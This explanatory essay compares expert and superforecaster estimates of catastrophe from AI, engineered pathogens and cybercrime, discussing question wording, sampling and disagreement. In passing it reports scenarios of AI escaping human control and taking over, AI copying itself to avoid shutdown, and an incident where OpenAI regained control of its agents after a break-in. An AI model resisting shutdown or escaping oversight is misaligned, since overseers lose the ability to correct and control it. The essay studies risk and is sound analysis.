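The estimates in the table cover different events. Ord, Carlsmith and the AI researchers would count a permanent machine takeover of the world that killed nobody, but the 2026 panel would not, because its question is about deaths. The panel would count a plague that killed a fifth of humanity, but Ord would not if the survivors recovered. The AI researchers' question also has no deadline, so it includes disasters centuries away.

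Estimates of "AI risk" often include misuse. The researchers answered a question about "future AI advances", which could cover a terrorist who designs a virus with a chatbot. In the previous round of their survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), respondents also estimated the chance of extinction or severe loss of power caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. The median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI could cause the disaster, so subtracting one figure from the other doesn't show how much of the danger comes from criminals.

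The same disaster could also fit in two rows, so adding the rows together could count it twice. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) describes a scenario from the research organisation RAND in which AI helps to design new pathogens, but people carry out the attack. One forecaster might call that an AI catastrophe and another an engineered pandemic.

Besides criminals, a government might use an engineered pathogen, or a laboratory might release one by accident. Williams reports that, by 2050, the superforecasters expected an average of 0.15 attacks by states that would kill more than 100,000 people, and 0.038 such attacks by other groups. On this measure, they considered governments about four times as dangerous as cults and terrorists. The median expert expected no attacks of that size from either, which is hard to reconcile with the 1% chance of extinction by 2100 that the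 experts gave. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected the two answers, or may have been thinking of a pathogen released by an AI system.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* comes closer to measuring how much AI adds to the danger from malicious people. The institute asked 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems. That fivefold increase is alarming, but human extinction would kill about 80,000 times as many people as the survey's threshold of 100,000.

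None of these studies included a question about whether hackers could cause human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 2026 panel only about financial losses from cybercrime. The median expert expected losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress, or $70 billion with rapid progress. The higher figure is only about 0.06% of what the world economy now produces in a year. The panel most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into vital infrastructure as likely causes of the much smaller disaster in the last row of the table. The probability in that row covers accidents as well as attacks, so it isn't an estimate for hackers alone.

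### Who answers, and what the question says

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the chance of "doom" from AI as far apart as 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy) and less than 0.01% (Yann LeCun), but warns that people mean different things by the word. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading laboratories, one of whom, Geoffrey Irving, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. The organisers admit that the group isn't representative, since they approached people they knew, and those with something to say were more likely to agree to be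 interviewed.

An audience can be just as unrepresentative, since people who attend a talk on extinction have probably thought about it more than most. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before a talk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI was about 50%, while AI researchers had given 5% in 2023. The two groups were asked slightly different questions, and AI had improved in the meantime, which may explain part of the gap.

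Small changes in wording can also change forecasts. The AI researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, they gave a date of 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions a gap of more than 69 years between the answers to two such wordings in an earlier round. Estimates of extinction may depend just as much on how the question is worded.

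### Bringing the two sides together

The 2022 tournament rewarded people for explaining their forecasts persuasively, and the organisers hoped this would bring their forecasts closer together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially when nobody could prove them wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

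The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing and explaining each other's positions, according to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The worried group's median forecast for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Participants on both sides could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

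Both groups gave about a 90% chance that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, meaning AI that is better than people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics expected this in 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often machines would develop deadly goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their forecasts for a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

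The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was METR or a similar group discovering that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The organisers calculated that learning whether such an event had happened would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The sceptics put little trust in long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations. The Hugging Face break-in was real, but OpenAI regained control of its agents, so it doesn't settle whether AI can avoid shutdown.

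Some of the disagreement came from different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that cleverer species have often wiped out less clever ones after arriving, as humans did to many large mammals. Neither assumption is unreasonable, but someone who starts from one is likely to find the other side's forecast strange.

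Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) reached a similar result in *Why They Disagree*, using AI language models to break down arguments that guests had made on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. On existential risk, the guests disagreed mostly about what would happen and what would cause it, rather than about present facts or moral values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Values and definitions mattered much more in arguments about friendship with chatbots.

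Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and the language models often had to supply premises the speakers left unstated. But the result matches that of the adversarial collaboration, and it is mildly encouraging because evidence can settle a dispute about causes more easily than one about values, though much of the evidence may come too late to be useful.

### What the numbers can support

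Nobody can score a forecast of extinction the way they could score a year of rain forecasts. If humanity survives to 2100, that will fit both the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. Accuracy on shorter-term questions is also an uncertain guide. In 2022 the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, but that doesn't prove they underestimated the chance of extinction.

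A person's estimate of the danger doesn't by itself determine which policy they support. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. One person might want this because of a 1% chance of disaster, while another might accept a 10% chance because they expect AI to cure diseases or think a pause would fail.

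Comparisons are most useful within one study, where the same definitions and deadline apply. Ord and both groups in the tournament rated AI as more dangerous than engineered pathogens. The tournament's figures also allow a rough calculation of expected deaths by 2100. Suppose that every catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly 10% of today's 8 billion people, or 800 million. For the superforecasters, AI's expected toll is

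(1.75% × 800 million) + (0.38% × 8 billion) ≈ 44 million

where 1.75% is their chance of an AI catastrophe that leaves survivors. For engineered pathogens it is

(0.79% × 800 million) + (0.01% × 8 billion) ≈ 7 million

By these figures, AI is about six times as dangerous as pathogens. The experts' figures give about 312 million deaths from AI and 96 million from pathogens, so AI is about three times as dangerous. These comparisons are only approximate because they combine medians.

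Carlsmith's estimate could change tenfold with his mood, and an error of that size in either of the superforecasters' totals could reverse their ranking. The calculation therefore gives some reason to take AI at least as seriously as engineered plagues. It can't show that machines acting alone are more dangerous than malicious people, because the AI total may include misuse and the pathogen total includes governments and accidents. The tournament had no question about how likely hackers were to kill a tenth of humanity, so they have no comparable total.
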